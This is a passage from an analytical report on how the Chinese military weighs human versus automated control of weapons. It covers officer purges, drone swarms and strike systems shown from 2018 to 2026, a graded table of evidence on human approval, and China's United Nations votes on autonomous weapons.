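A human decision in the PLA can therefore involve two people and a committee, which takes longer than having one officer decide. In an emergency, either the commander or the political officer may decide alone, but the committee must review the decision afterwards. T2COM takes this rule from a Chinese military encyclopedia of the 1990s, so the current version may differ. T2COM also says the PLA is looking at AI as a way to speed up decisions.

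Junior leaders in the PLA have much less freedom than their American counterparts. For much of its history the PLA had no professional corps of non-commissioned officers, which Small Wars Journal traces partly to the Party's wish for firm political control. Some PLA officers would like to copy the "mission command" that Western armies try to practise, in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates choose how to reach it. Wortzel describes a 2018 exercise in which trainee sergeants ran a whole missile firing unit; in earlier drills they had only carried out an instructor's orders at their own positions. In 2022, four officers made a theoretical case for mission command in the PLA's leading doctrinal journal. RAND, an American research organisation, expects adoption to be "uneven and incomplete" because mission command conflicts with the Party's preference for central command (Beauchamp-Mustafaga,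 Ke and colleagues, 2026, *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future War with the United States*).

### Distrust of officers as a reason to automate

The PLA criticises its own commanders in public, often in numbered slogans. The best known is the "five incapables" of 2015. *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko, 2019) explains that it means some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or cope with surprises. In an earlier slogan, the "three whethers" of 2014, the question of whether the armed forces can keep to the Party's absolute leadership comes before the question of whether they can win.

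Lack of combat experience is another common complaint. In 2009 Zhang Youxia, then a regional commander, warned that the PLA had not fought for many years and that the gap with foreign armies was growing daily. Blasko reports that "peace disease" and two similar terms for complacency appeared about 565 times in PLA Daily between 2012 and mid-2018.

Such slogans do not show how widespread the problems are, because the "five incapables" applies to "some" commanders and the PLA uses criticism to spur its units on. Some units looked for faults to impress their superiors, which the newspaper mocked as a "problem show". But the criticism appears mainly in Chinese, for the PLA's own readers, so it is unlikely to be a trick to make foreigners complacent. The Pentagon's 2023 report to Congress also concluded that the criticism reflected "genuine anxieties" among China's leaders, according to the Taipei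 Times (2023).

Since 2023 Xi has removed a large part of the high command. The first removed included the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and the defence minister, Li Shangfu. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the Commission's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. China removed both from the state version of the Commission on 28 August, leaving two active members out of seven (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). In September the Party expelled them for alleged disloyalty and corruption (Ruberry, *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, 2026).

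The removals continued through the autumn. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that the Party expelled 33 people on 29 October and that five of the seven seats were still empty. The only remaining member besides Xi is Zhang Shengmin, a former commissar who has led the purge and never commanded troops in the field. By mid-November he had a seat on the Politburo (Wright, 2026, *China's Military Purges Accelerate*).

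Software might make up for some of this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Its report, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), concludes that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. It adds that such systems can centralise command. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A companion essay by the same researchers, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), argues that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and that the PLA may use AI as an alternative to its officers.

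Chinese theorists had similar hopes earlier. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) found that they expected collaboration between people and machines to greatly improve centralised decision-making. If one headquarters can see the whole battlefield and direct every drone, it needs fewer local commanders who can think for themselves.

This inference conflates leaders' doubts about an officer's competence with doubts about the officer's loyalty. Decision support helps with incompetence without replacing the officer. Of the "five incapables", it could help most with judging a situation and least with handling surprises, because a model is least reliable when events do not resemble its training data.

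Disloyalty gives leaders a stronger reason to replace officers with machines. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. A machine given the right access codes would have carried out the order. But people have to write, maintain and guard those codes, so leaders would still depend on the loyalty of engineers and technicians. The official charges against Zhang and Liu were disloyalty and corruption, while the procurement requests are mostly evidence of worry about competence, so the two sets of evidence support each other less than they seem to.

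The idea of replacing officers has almost no support in PLA Daily. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 with the usual assurance that the commander has final authority. That number rose 3.4-fold, but articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so the assurance has become only slightly more common relative to those articles.

Lim also makes the more practical objection that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear. Software that relies on their reports about readiness, supplies or personnel will reproduce their exaggerations. The Commission warned against "fabricated training results" in new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025. Systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those that recognise ships, have much less of this problem. A purge therefore damages the software that would advise Xi more than the software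 that would pick out a target, and it may make automation look most attractive for tasks close to firing a weapon.

### Absolute control as a reason to keep people

The same distrust may also be a reason not to automate. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, writes that Chinese leaders may be reluctant to give control "to individual humans, let alone machines", for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command". She had leaned slightly the other way in 2017, but by 2020 she found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other armed forces to take people out of the loop. She expected the PLA to keep people in or on the loop in the near term, partly because the technology was immature, but thought it might put expediency ahead of safety if human involvement became a liability.

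Some of the evidence for this view is institutional. The PLA keeps its simulated AI commander inside a laboratory, which Chen connects to the rule that only the Commission can mobilise troops. In its 2022 Geneva paper, China likewise wrote that acceptable autonomous weapons must be manageable and possible to suspend at any time, a requirement that suits both its diplomats and a Party that fears losing control. Timothy Heath of RAND argues that the PLA remains focused on upholding Party rule, "not preparing for war" (Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military’s Doubtful Combat Readiness*). If he is right, its leaders would give up some speed in battle to be more certain who controls the weapons.

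There is also an ideological case against automation. Mao wrote in 1938 that weapons matter in war but people decide it, and PLA authors still repeat this. A 2018 PLA Daily article called humans the "leading factor" in war, however far AI advances. This teaching makes it awkward for an officer to propose in print that machines should take over. But it has little bearing on whether a human must approve each attack, since people also decide a war by building the machines and choosing where to send them. Authors also use such quotations to protect themselves from criticism. The four officers who recommended mission command in 2022 cited Engels and Mao, and Wortzel reads this as a defense against the charge of promoting a Western idea.

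Lim's counts show that when PLA Daily explains why commanders must decide, it mentions operations and responsibility more than 20 times as often as Party control. Its usual reason is that a machine cannot be held responsible for a war. This is evidence against the view that the newspaper defends human command for the Party's sake, but Lim warns against making too much of the ratio, because officers may use professional language to defend their own standing. The ratio does suggest that fear of losing Party control is more prominent in foreign analysis than in the PLA's published reasoning, though the Party may not want to advertise such a fear.

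A machine is also not necessarily harder to control than an officer. A torpedo that attacks anything with a certain sonar signature is quite predictable, unlike a large neural network that plans a campaign. A Party worried about unpredictability should object to particular technologies, mainly those that act in unfamiliar situations or could start a major conflict.

### Control by the leadership and control over each strike

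Both inferences can be right if they apply to different decisions. The leadership can still decide when to start a war, which enemies to attack and when to use nuclear weapons while letting software select individual ships or vehicles as targets. PLA researchers proposed roughly this division in 2019, as described above. Chen reports that drones and robot dogs at the front are similarly gaining the power to fire while people keep command at headquarters.

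In The Washington Times (2025), Wortzel sees a contradiction between Xi's agreement to keep AI away from the control of nuclear weapons and the PLA's "aggressive push" towards AI-enabled attacks at lower levels. The two do conflict if the aim is to preserve human judgement in general, but they make sense together if the aim is to preserve the Party's authority, because a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the Party and a mistaken attack on a truck almost certainly would not.

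The table separates control by the leadership from human judgement over each strike.

| | A person judges each strike | Nobody judges each strike |
|---|---|---|
| The leadership can direct and stop the attack | Headquarters approves every target | Headquarters releases a drone swarm and can recall it |
| The leadership has lost contact | The local commander decides | The swarm carries on by itself |

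A leadership that cares only about its own control will accept anything in the top row and fear everything in the bottom row, including the human commander. Under the law of armed conflict, the right-hand column is more worrying, because nobody there weighs civilian harm in the particular attack. A Chinese document could use "human control" to describe the recallable swarm in the top right because the leadership can call it back, but the term would mislead readers about how individual strikes are decided.

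The earlier inequality had leaders keep the human step when the harm they answer for exceeded the cost of delay. The fear of losing control adds one term:

*a × e × H + C > q × L*

*C* is the leadership's own expected loss if a machine escapes its control, for example by starting a war or following a hacker's commands. *H* now covers only harm to others, so that no loss is counted twice. In the earlier example, leaders who answered for 30% of the harm weighed 1.2 against 2 and delegated. If *C* is 2, the left side rises to 3.2 and even these leaders keep the person, as they would for any *C* above 0.8.

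The same term also captures the first inference, because officers can escape control too. Suppose keeping an officer in the decision exposes the leadership to an expected loss of 1.5 from disobedience. The machine is then only 0.5 worse than the officer, the left side falls to 1.7, and the leaders delegate. So the two schools disagree largely about whether Xi fears his machines more than his officers, and by how much.

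The answer will vary with the weapon. For a ship's defence gun that fires only at incoming missiles, *C* might be 0.1, which gives 1.3 and favours automation. For missiles aimed at American bases, *C* might be 10. With the other numbers unchanged, the leaders would automate the gun and keep control of the missiles themselves. This is again the division between tactical and strategic decisions, and the leaders can reach it without valuing human judgement for its own sake.

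### A jammed link in the Taiwan Strait

Jamming makes the choice harder because it can cut the leadership out of a decision while leaving local officers in it. In a hypothetical case, a PLA brigade has 40 armed drones over the Taiwan Strait during a blockade. Headquarters has authorised attacks on Taiwanese warships in a marked zone but must approve any attack on a foreign ship. Taiwanese jamming cuts the brigade's link to headquarters but not its link to the drones. The drones then find a warship that will leave the zone in six minutes, and the software rates it as 80% likely to be Taiwanese and 20% likely to be American.

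If the Party automates because it distrusts its officers, the leadership will write its orders into the software beforehand and lock them. For example, headquarters might set the threshold for an attack at 75%. If the drones then attacked a ship that a brigade commander suspected was American, he could not stop them, even with a working link, because the Party would have chosen its preset instructions over his judgement.

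If the Party's need for control rules out unpredictable systems, the drones will be programmed to hold fire whenever they lose contact with headquarters. They will follow the ship or turn back, and the ship will escape. The brigade commander will still have no authority to attack, because leaders who distrust machines may also distrust him.

A third possibility is that the commander or the commissar decides alone under the emergency rule and explains the decision to the Party committee later. This is mission command, and neither inference predicts it. A person would still judge whether to strike, but would have strong reasons to be timid. An officer might lose a promotion for letting a Taiwanese ship go, but in a year when generals have lost their careers for less, he would have more to fear from sinking an American destroyer and perhaps starting a war that Xi did not want.

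RAND's researchers think the PLA could move towards mission command because it needs commanders who can carry on when communications fail. They also describe a half-hearted version in which senior leaders favour delegation, middle-ranking commanders don't trust their subordinates, and some units exceed their authority in a crisis. If the leadership keeps central command instead, it may make more use of "skip-echelon" orders, which go directly from the top to low-level units (Military Times' *China’s military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025)). Those orders need a working link, so they don't help a brigade whose communications are jammed. Bassler and Noon identify the same weakness in intelligentized warfare as a whole, because a highly centralised system gives the enemy an obvious target.

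Under the mixed policy, the drones could attack only ships that they identify as Taiwanese with near certainty, perhaps 99%, so the ship in the example would escape. This protects the Party fairly well from a war with the United States, as long as the software's percentages are accurate. But nobody would check whether a ship identified as Taiwanese is trying to surrender or has picked up civilians from the water.

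Jamming also changes both sides of the inequality. If the drones hold fire whenever they lose contact with headquarters, Taiwan can protect its ships by jamming, and the harm from delay might rise from 2 to 5. Leaders with 3.2 on the left side would then delegate if nothing else changed. But jamming would also prevent them from recalling the weapons. If that doubled *C* from 2 to 4, the left side would rise to 5.2, and they would narrowly decide against delegating. So even for leaders who care little about foreign lives, the need for speed may not be enough reason to delegate.

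If the jamming also cut the link between the brigade and its drones, no officer could decide whether to attack, and the drones would have to break off or attack on their own. Distrust of officers would then be irrelevant, and the fear of losing control would be the only reason not to let the drones continue.

### Evidence that would tell the two apart

The purges are weak evidence for either side. A leader may remove officers because he plans to rely on machines and needs officers less, or because he plans to keep people in charge of force and needs those people to be loyal. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, expects Xi to put loyalty before competence when he fills the empty seats, which would fit both plans. PLA Daily's assurances about commanders are also weak evidence, since the newspaper would probably print them in either case.

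Observing how PLA weapons behave when they lose contact would be much more informative. Foreign ships and aircraft can sometimes monitor Chinese exercises under jamming and see whether drones turn back, circle or continue. One exercise would show little, because the drones may behave differently in war or towards different targets. A consistent pattern over several years would be hard to dismiss, especially if drones continued towards simulated Taiwanese ships but turned back from others.

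Procurement documents could show who can overrule whom. A request for software that stops a brigade from changing its targets would point to distrust of officers. A request for weapons that shut down unless they receive a new signal from headquarters, or that need codes from both the commander and the commissar, would point to fear of the machines. Probasco and colleagues had access only to unclassified requests and left most of the ones for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, so the most relevant documents may still be unread or secret.

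Researchers could also compare commands that lost many senior officers in the purges with commands that lost few. If distrust drives automation, the first group should afterwards request more systems that bypass local commanders. The comparison could mislead, because the Rocket Force lost many leaders but also has unusually strong technical reasons to automate, and because requests may fall for a while simply because nobody is in post to sign them. Another test will be possible later, once Xi has filled the vacancies. If he trusts the new commanders and the PLA's interest in bypassing them fades, distrust was probably an important cause. If he trusts them and that interest keeps growing, speed and jamming are the better explanation.

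## What China has built and what is known of the human role, 2018 to 2026

Whether the Party trusts machines more than officers matters in practice only for weapons that work. Since 2018, Chinese companies and the PLA have displayed armed drones, robots and command programs at air shows, in parades and on state television. They have revealed much about payloads, numbers and speed, but very little about who approves an attack.

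### A helicopter drone and a speech

Two early cases added to foreign suspicion that China was already giving up human control. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, described both in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS.

The drone maker Ziyan had sold a 38 kg helicopter drone, the Blowfish A2, to the United Arab Emirates, and was reportedly negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Ziyan offered it with missiles or machine guns, and said on its website that it "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes". This could describe a drone that flies itself to coordinates a person has entered and fires at the building there, or one that searches an area and picks its own target. The second is what the ICRC means by an autonomous weapon.

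In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese firms were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Kania thinks he had a Ziyan product in mind. Esper was describing the advertising, and without a public test in which Ziyan's Blowfish chose a target, the case is mainly evidence of what the company thought buyers wanted.

Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state-owned arms maker Norinco, gave the speech at a defence forum in Beijing on 25 October 2018. He predicted that on future battlefields "there will be no people fighting", and that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. His remarks about command were more striking, since remote-controlled drones would also take people off the battlefield. He said, without elaborating, that AI might transform a command structure "dominated by humans" into one dominated by an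 "AI cluster". Allen considered this consistent with broader thinking in Chinese military circles. But Zeng was also describing the future market for his company's products, which have changed more slowly than he forecast. In November 2024, weeks before 2025 began, Norinco was promoting a targeting system that left the commands to fire to people.

### One drone, two modes

Kania pointed out in 2020 that outsiders can't readily tell from a weapon's appearance whether it is autonomous or under remote control. Much of the difference lies in the software. Suppose an attack drone has a camera, a computer, a radio and a warhead, and works through five steps:

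1. It flies to an area and searches.
2. The software detects an object in the camera picture.
3. It compares the object with stored images of, say, missile launchers.
4. It sends the picture to an operator and waits for approval.
5. It dives.

An engineer can turn this into an autonomous weapon by removing step 4, which may mean changing one setting before take-off. The airframe, radio and warhead stay the same, and so does film of the attack, because any approval happens on a screen elsewhere. Even footage of an operator at a console would not show whether a human approved the attack, since the operator may only be watching.

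Some Chinese designers want commanders to be able to choose how closely they control a weapon. Kania quotes a senior missile designer at the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, who expected commanders to control future cruise missiles "in a real-time manner", use "a fire-and-forget mode" or add tasks in flight. An observer could not tell from a photograph of such a missile which option its crew had chosen.

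If footage of a strike would look the same whether or not a person approved the attack, it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the human role. An analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance that a drone attacks without approval should still think so after watching such footage of it hitting a truck. In a better test, the testers would cut every radio link before the drone found its target, and the people who programmed the flight wouldn't know the target's position. If the drone still attacked, nobody could have approved that particular target.

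Companies exaggerate autonomy in their brochures to win customers, but they could also exaggerate the human role to reassure Chinese generals or foreign buyers. Kania warns that Chinese state media may deliberately publish misleading reports.

Inspectors who could read the software would learn much more, but engineers could install another version the next day. The most useful record would be a timestamped log of a real attack, which would show whether an operator approved the strike and how long that person had to think after receiving the picture. The PLA would hold that log and has little reason to publish it.

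### Swarms in the air and at sea

On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television first showed the full firing sequence of Atlas, a drone swarm system from the state-owned electronics group CETC. The system consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). According to We Are The Mighty's *China's Atlas System*, reconnaissance drones identified a target vehicle among decoys. One truck then launched 48 drones at three-second intervals, which takes under two and a half minutes, and one of the drones destroyed the target.

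The footage can't establish the website's conclusion that "No human picked the target." Someone in the command vehicle could have selected the target from the reconnaissance picture before the strike drones locked on, and the view from the attacking drone's camera would have been identical. Because this was a demonstration, the people who set out the decoys also knew which vehicle was real.

CETC's engineers made a bolder claim in a 2026 television video quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). They said that their drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal" and operate "entirely on their own without human controls". One person is supposed to control 96 of them. The engineers' word "mission" could cover drones that choose new targets after losing the signal, which would leave humans out of the loop, or drones that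 carry out a human decision because a person assigned their targets before launch.

In January 2026 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology presented an even larger swarm. State television reported on 20 January that one soldier could control more than 200 drones in the university's test, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). The drones communicate with one another and switch between scouting, acting as decoys and striking, while the soldier orders a result instead of flying each aircraft, as DroneXL (2026) describes it. If the soldier ordered them to destroy any radar in a valley, rather than one particular radar, the drones would choose the target. A university researcher said that the drones can plan their own routes when jammed, but a drone that does so may still wait for permission to attack.

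The number of drones matters less than the number of targets each operator must judge. If each target takes 15 seconds, as in the earlier missile example, one soldier would need 50 minutes to approve 200 targets, and ten soldiers would need five minutes. The Atlas demonstration had only one target. A large swarm therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped approving attacks, but a force that boasts of needing one operator for 200 drones leaves that operator little time for each decision if there are many targets. There are also options between piloting and full autonomy. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as technically easy to let drones under one operator respond automatically to some threats.

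In September 2026, CETC's research institute gave a more modest assessment of swarms than CETC's engineers gave on television. The institute wrote that swarms of identical drones could recover from losses, interference and broken communications, but still had trouble recognising small targets in cluttered surroundings. Swarms of different vehicles remained a challenge under heavy jamming. The institute also described fully autonomous learning during operations as a future goal, so by its account Chinese swarms would not yet meet China's own test for a banned weapon. It complained of duplicated projects and of hype. These admissions are more credible than a manufacturer's boasts, although CETC was also making a case for more research. The institute's five criteria for judging swarms were survivability, awareness, planning, execution and learning, and did not include human supervision.

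Other researchers are trying to build swarms that don't need radio links. In June, DroneXL (2026) dismissed as "noise" the 100% figure attached to a Chinese claim about a swarm that hunts through jamming, but took the aim seriously. The United States, Russia and NATO are pursuing it too. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in a war over Taiwan. A mistaken identification would be most likely to kill civilians in crowded streets. However, research papers describe systems that researchers want to build, which military units may not have.

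The public record on systems at sea is thinner. Kania mentions a 2018 armed-forces exercise that used an underwater glider, and an uncrewed surface vessel called JARI that a state shipbuilder revealed that year for the Chinese navy and for export. She judged that fully autonomous submarines were still a long-term goal. Hively (2026), in *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*, reported that a Chinese team set a world record with 116 underwater drones in November 2026. Moving together is different from choosing a target, but underwater swarms deserve attention because radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an operator can't easily approve each attack by a submerged vehicle, even without enemy jamming.

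The PLA also publishes footage of real units. In August 2026, China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) showed army drones scouting and striking an uncrewed boat. The caption describes the boat as "unidentified" and does not mention who approved the strike. The Asia Society reports that a navy exercise in January 2026 used attack drones as the enemy, and the defenders responded with ship-launched missiles. Crews facing several waves of low-flying drones would have a strong reason to switch their defences to automatic mode.

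### One-way attack drones and uncrewed combat aircraft

At the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC displayed the CS-200 and CS-500, one-way attack drones similar to the Iranian Shahed models that Russia uses in Ukraine. AsiaOne's *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026) lists payloads of 50 kg for the CS-200 and 100 kg for the CS-500. AVIC planned to use car-manufacturing methods to make 10,000 a year, and possibly as many as 100,000. The drones can reportedly attack in autonomous swarms, and the state-owned Global Times said "continuous updates based on operational data" could improve them.

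The production figures are for capacity, and some systems at the show were still prototypes. The figures also don't show whether a person or the drone would choose the target. Planners could enter an airfield's coordinates before launch, in which case a person has chosen the target however many drones fly there. The same aircraft could instead search for air-defence radars on its own. A software update could switch a stored drone from one mode to the other, and foreign observers would see no sign of the change.

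Norinco brought small armed drones, some only 20 cm wide, that can attack squads of soldiers or individuals. If these picked their own targets, they would be among the anti-personnel weapons that the ICRC most wants to ban. But the swarm photographed at the show consisted of "first-person-view" strike drones, which a pilot normally steers by watching the drone's camera feed. That label suggests remote control, though the word "swarm" suggests that software handles some of the control.

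The larger uncrewed aircraft are further along in development, and the PLA Air Force already uses the GJ-1 and GJ-2 for reconnaissance and precision strikes. Their designer called the GJ-1 "highly intelligent", partly because it could land by itself in unexpected conditions. In 2020 Kania described the air force's advanced drones as having limited autonomy that engineers could extend. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, reported that a state aerospace academy would show full-scale operational examples of two newer combat drones, the CH-7 and CH-9. An aircraft can be ready to fly without being in service, and neither fact shows who releases its weapons.

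A military parade in Beijing in September 2025 prominently featured uncrewed vehicles, including autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets (The Decoder, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*). A pilot flying nearby would have a shorter and perhaps more reliable link to the uncrewed aircraft than a distant headquarters would. The US Department of Defense expects China's next generation of fighters to guide uncrewed aircraft in combat and to be operational by 2035 (*Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*, 2025). Two prototypes of these fighters first flew in December 2024. Guiding could mean approving every shot, or only assigning a task and leaving the aircraft to carry it out.

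### Ground robots

In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that supports combat units, drives itself at 50 km/h and runs on a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, describes the autonomy as covering combat support. Driving and firing are separate functions, so an army could let a vehicle navigate by itself while allowing only a remote operator to fire.

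China has also used armed robot dogs made by Unitree in military drills, according to state media images cited in the investigation. In November 2024 the PLA asked suppliers for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether any supplier had delivered them. At an arms fair in Riyadh in February 2026, a state-linked firm offered a robot dog carrying four anti-tank missiles for export. RUSI describes it as ready for production. None of this shows that the dogs select targets themselves.

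### Command software and what the PLA asks for

Zeng predicted in 2018 that AI would become the "brain" of future war. The Chinese firm U-Tenet now sells a program called Tianji as a cloud-based "decision-making brain" for planning operations and analysing intelligence. Despite the slogan, these are the tasks of a staff officer who advises a commander. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* reports that U-Tenet built its software on more than a million documents and 300 terabytes of military images.

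Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System is closer to a weapon. In a PLA exercise it dispatched drones, tracked targets, drew up strike plans, sent firing data to units and carried out follow-up strikes. According to the video at Norinco's stand in Zhuhai in 2024, it did almost all of this autonomously, except for giving the commands to fire.

This is the clearest statement about human approval for any of the Chinese systems here, though it comes from the seller. It is also unclear whether one command covers the follow-up strikes. If a gunner must approve each new shot, a person stays in the loop throughout. If the first command lets the system continue until it has destroyed the target, people are at most on the loop after the opening shot. Even if each shot needs approval, the person giving the command depends on software for the target, the plan and the firing data.

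Some performance claims for planning software are hard to interpret. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison gives the human team about 17 seconds per scenario, which is very little time to consider different terrain and forces. Either the people were doing something much simpler than planning, or the researchers underestimated how long they would need. A commander may also take longer to check a recommendation than the 48 seconds the software took to produce it.

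The PLA's purchasing documents are better evidence of its intentions because they are written for suppliers, not foreign buyers. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the AI requests from 2023 and 2024 had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The American military divides targeting into six steps, and most of the targeting requests concerned the first three: finding a target, identifying its location and type, and tracking it. A few concerned the last step, assessing the damage. The PLA was therefore openly asking for help with observing and understanding the situation much more than with deciding to attack.

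That pattern is only partly reassuring, because the study left out secret requests and most requests for robots. Better recognition software also makes it easier to remove human approval later, since the software that marks a ship for an officer could guide a missile without anyone confirming the target. The documents Reuters reviewed included two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human intervention. Patents often describe things that nobody has built, and Reuters could not establish how many of the products existed.

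### Grading the evidence

The table shows separately how developed the hardware is and what evidence there is that it attacks without human approval. Reports on Chinese weapons often merge these two questions. "Advertised" means a maker or state media has described a capability. "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it in a test or exercise, "fielded" means military units have it, and "used in combat" means a force has used it in a war.

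| System | Hardware | Attack without human approval | What is known about approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowfish A2, 2019 | Advertised; sold to the UAE | Advertised, in ambiguous words | Nothing reliable |
| GJ-1 and GJ-2 aircraft | Fielded | No public evidence | Autonomy was limited in 2020 |
| Norinco's strike system, 2024 | Demonstrated in a PLA exercise | Not claimed | People give the commands to fire, according to the maker |
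| Armed robot dogs, to 2026 | Demonstrated in drills | No public evidence | Unclear |
| University swarm of 200 drones, January 2026 | Demonstrated | Not clearly claimed | One soldier orders effects |
| Atlas and CETC's swarm claims, 2026 | Demonstrated | Advertised, in ambiguous words | Atlas has a command vehicle, but its crew's role is unclear |
| Underwater swarm, November 2026 | Demonstrated | No public evidence | Unclear |
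| CS-200 and CS-500, December 2026 | Advertised | Advertised as autonomous swarms | Unclear |
| Tianji software | Advertised | Does not apply | Helps people plan |

The hardware often has a higher grade than its autonomy. For example, the GJ-2 is in service, but no public evidence shows it choosing targets by itself. A reader who sees "fielded" and "autonomous" in the same article can easily conclude that China has fielded an autonomous weapon, even when the article's evidence does not show this.

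No system in the table has the grade "used in combat" for the PLA. The Pentagon notes that China's armed forces have never fought with their current equipment. They study other wars closely, but The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) points to the limits of learning from a war that China is not fighting. Foreign forces have used Chinese drones in war. Kania mentions that Islamic State turned consumer models from the company DJI into improvised bombs, but this is not evidence of PLA practice or of autonomous targeting. The doubts that Bresnick collected from Chinese experts are another reason not to assume that a system would work in battle because it succeeded in a demonstration.

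### An American drone programme beside the Chinese ones

The closest American counterpart to the swarms is Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in 2023. The program aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, and officials described it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon also wanted to field AI-enabled swarms by 2027. In January 2026, DroneXL reported that the Pentagon was struggling to make different systems work together and had not publicly matched the scale of the Chinese university's test.

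China had publicly shown more drones flying under one operator than the United States had. This lead is limited, because the Chinese flight was a controlled test and would be graded "demonstrated", while the US Replicator programme aimed to equip units and reach "fielded". Either country may also have better swarms that it has not shown.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight obstacles to American adoption of AI, including technical problems, industrial limits, the difficulty of integrating systems, testing requirements and oversight. CETC's complaints about incompatible standards suggest that China also has trouble integrating systems. If the PLA faces fewer testing and oversight requirements, it could field drones sooner. But this would be true both of drones whose operators approve every attack and of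 drones that need no operator, so faster fielding would not by itself show that China had removed people from decisions to attack.

The word "autonomous" is no clearer in American announcements than in Chinese ones. A goal of fielding thousands of "autonomous" drones leaves open whether they navigate by themselves, recognise targets or attack without human approval. Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that attack without such approval, after senior review. An analyst in Beijing who applied Esper's standard to American announcements could issue much the same warning about the United States.

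Probasco and colleagues name the American Maven Smart System as a counterpart to the decision-support software the PLA is requesting. The US military has used Maven in its war on Iran, whereas Norinco's strike system is known only from an exercise and a sales video. American officers therefore have more experience of approving targets at the speed of software, though Maven's use does not mean that the United States has removed people from attacks. On the public evidence, China has gone further in claiming that its weapons can act without people, but neither country has shown that it leads in actually removing them.

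## China in the United Nations talks, 2023 to 2026

China's votes and many of its drafting proposals at the United Nations are public, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether a Chinese drone needs an operator's approval before it attacks. These votes and proposals show how China responds when other states try to turn a ban it says it supports into agreed text.

### Votes in the General Assembly

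The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but they pass by majority vote, so a single state can't block them as it can in Geneva. Every member state sits on the First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes on each draft a few weeks before the full Assembly does. In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views, and in the 2024 resolution it arranged informal consultations in New York for May 2025. The table gives the First Committee votes.

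| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Unconfirmed |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| October 2026 | 163 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The missing votes matter because a move from abstaining to voting in favour would be one of the few clear signs that China's position had changed. In the two years when China is confirmed to have abstained, Russia voted against. China therefore showed less opposition than Russia, but it also withheld its support from resolutions that more than 150 states backed.

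In October 2025, a few weeks before that year's vote, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons. This statement is the nearest thing to an explanation of why China abstained. The resolutions also gave New York a role, so abstaining is consistent with wanting to keep the subject in Geneva. But that preference doesn't fully explain the abstention, since many governments that shared it voted in favour. China also took part in the New York consultations, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists it among the speakers on 12 May 2025.

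### "When the conditions are mature"

In the same October statement, China said it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on a working characterisation of the weapons and the scope of the regulation. It had taken a similar position in 2016, when it wanted a definition before anything else.

China can reasonably argue for defining the weapons before negotiating, because a government can't judge what it would give up under a prohibition until it knows which weapons are covered. A vague definition would also make it easier for each party to exempt its own arsenal. Pakistan argued against this order in August 2026, telling the experts that no arms control agreement under the Convention had started from a perfect description, and that states refine such descriptions by negotiating and by applying them. If Pakistan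 is right, China is asking states to settle a description in advance that they can only reach by negotiating.

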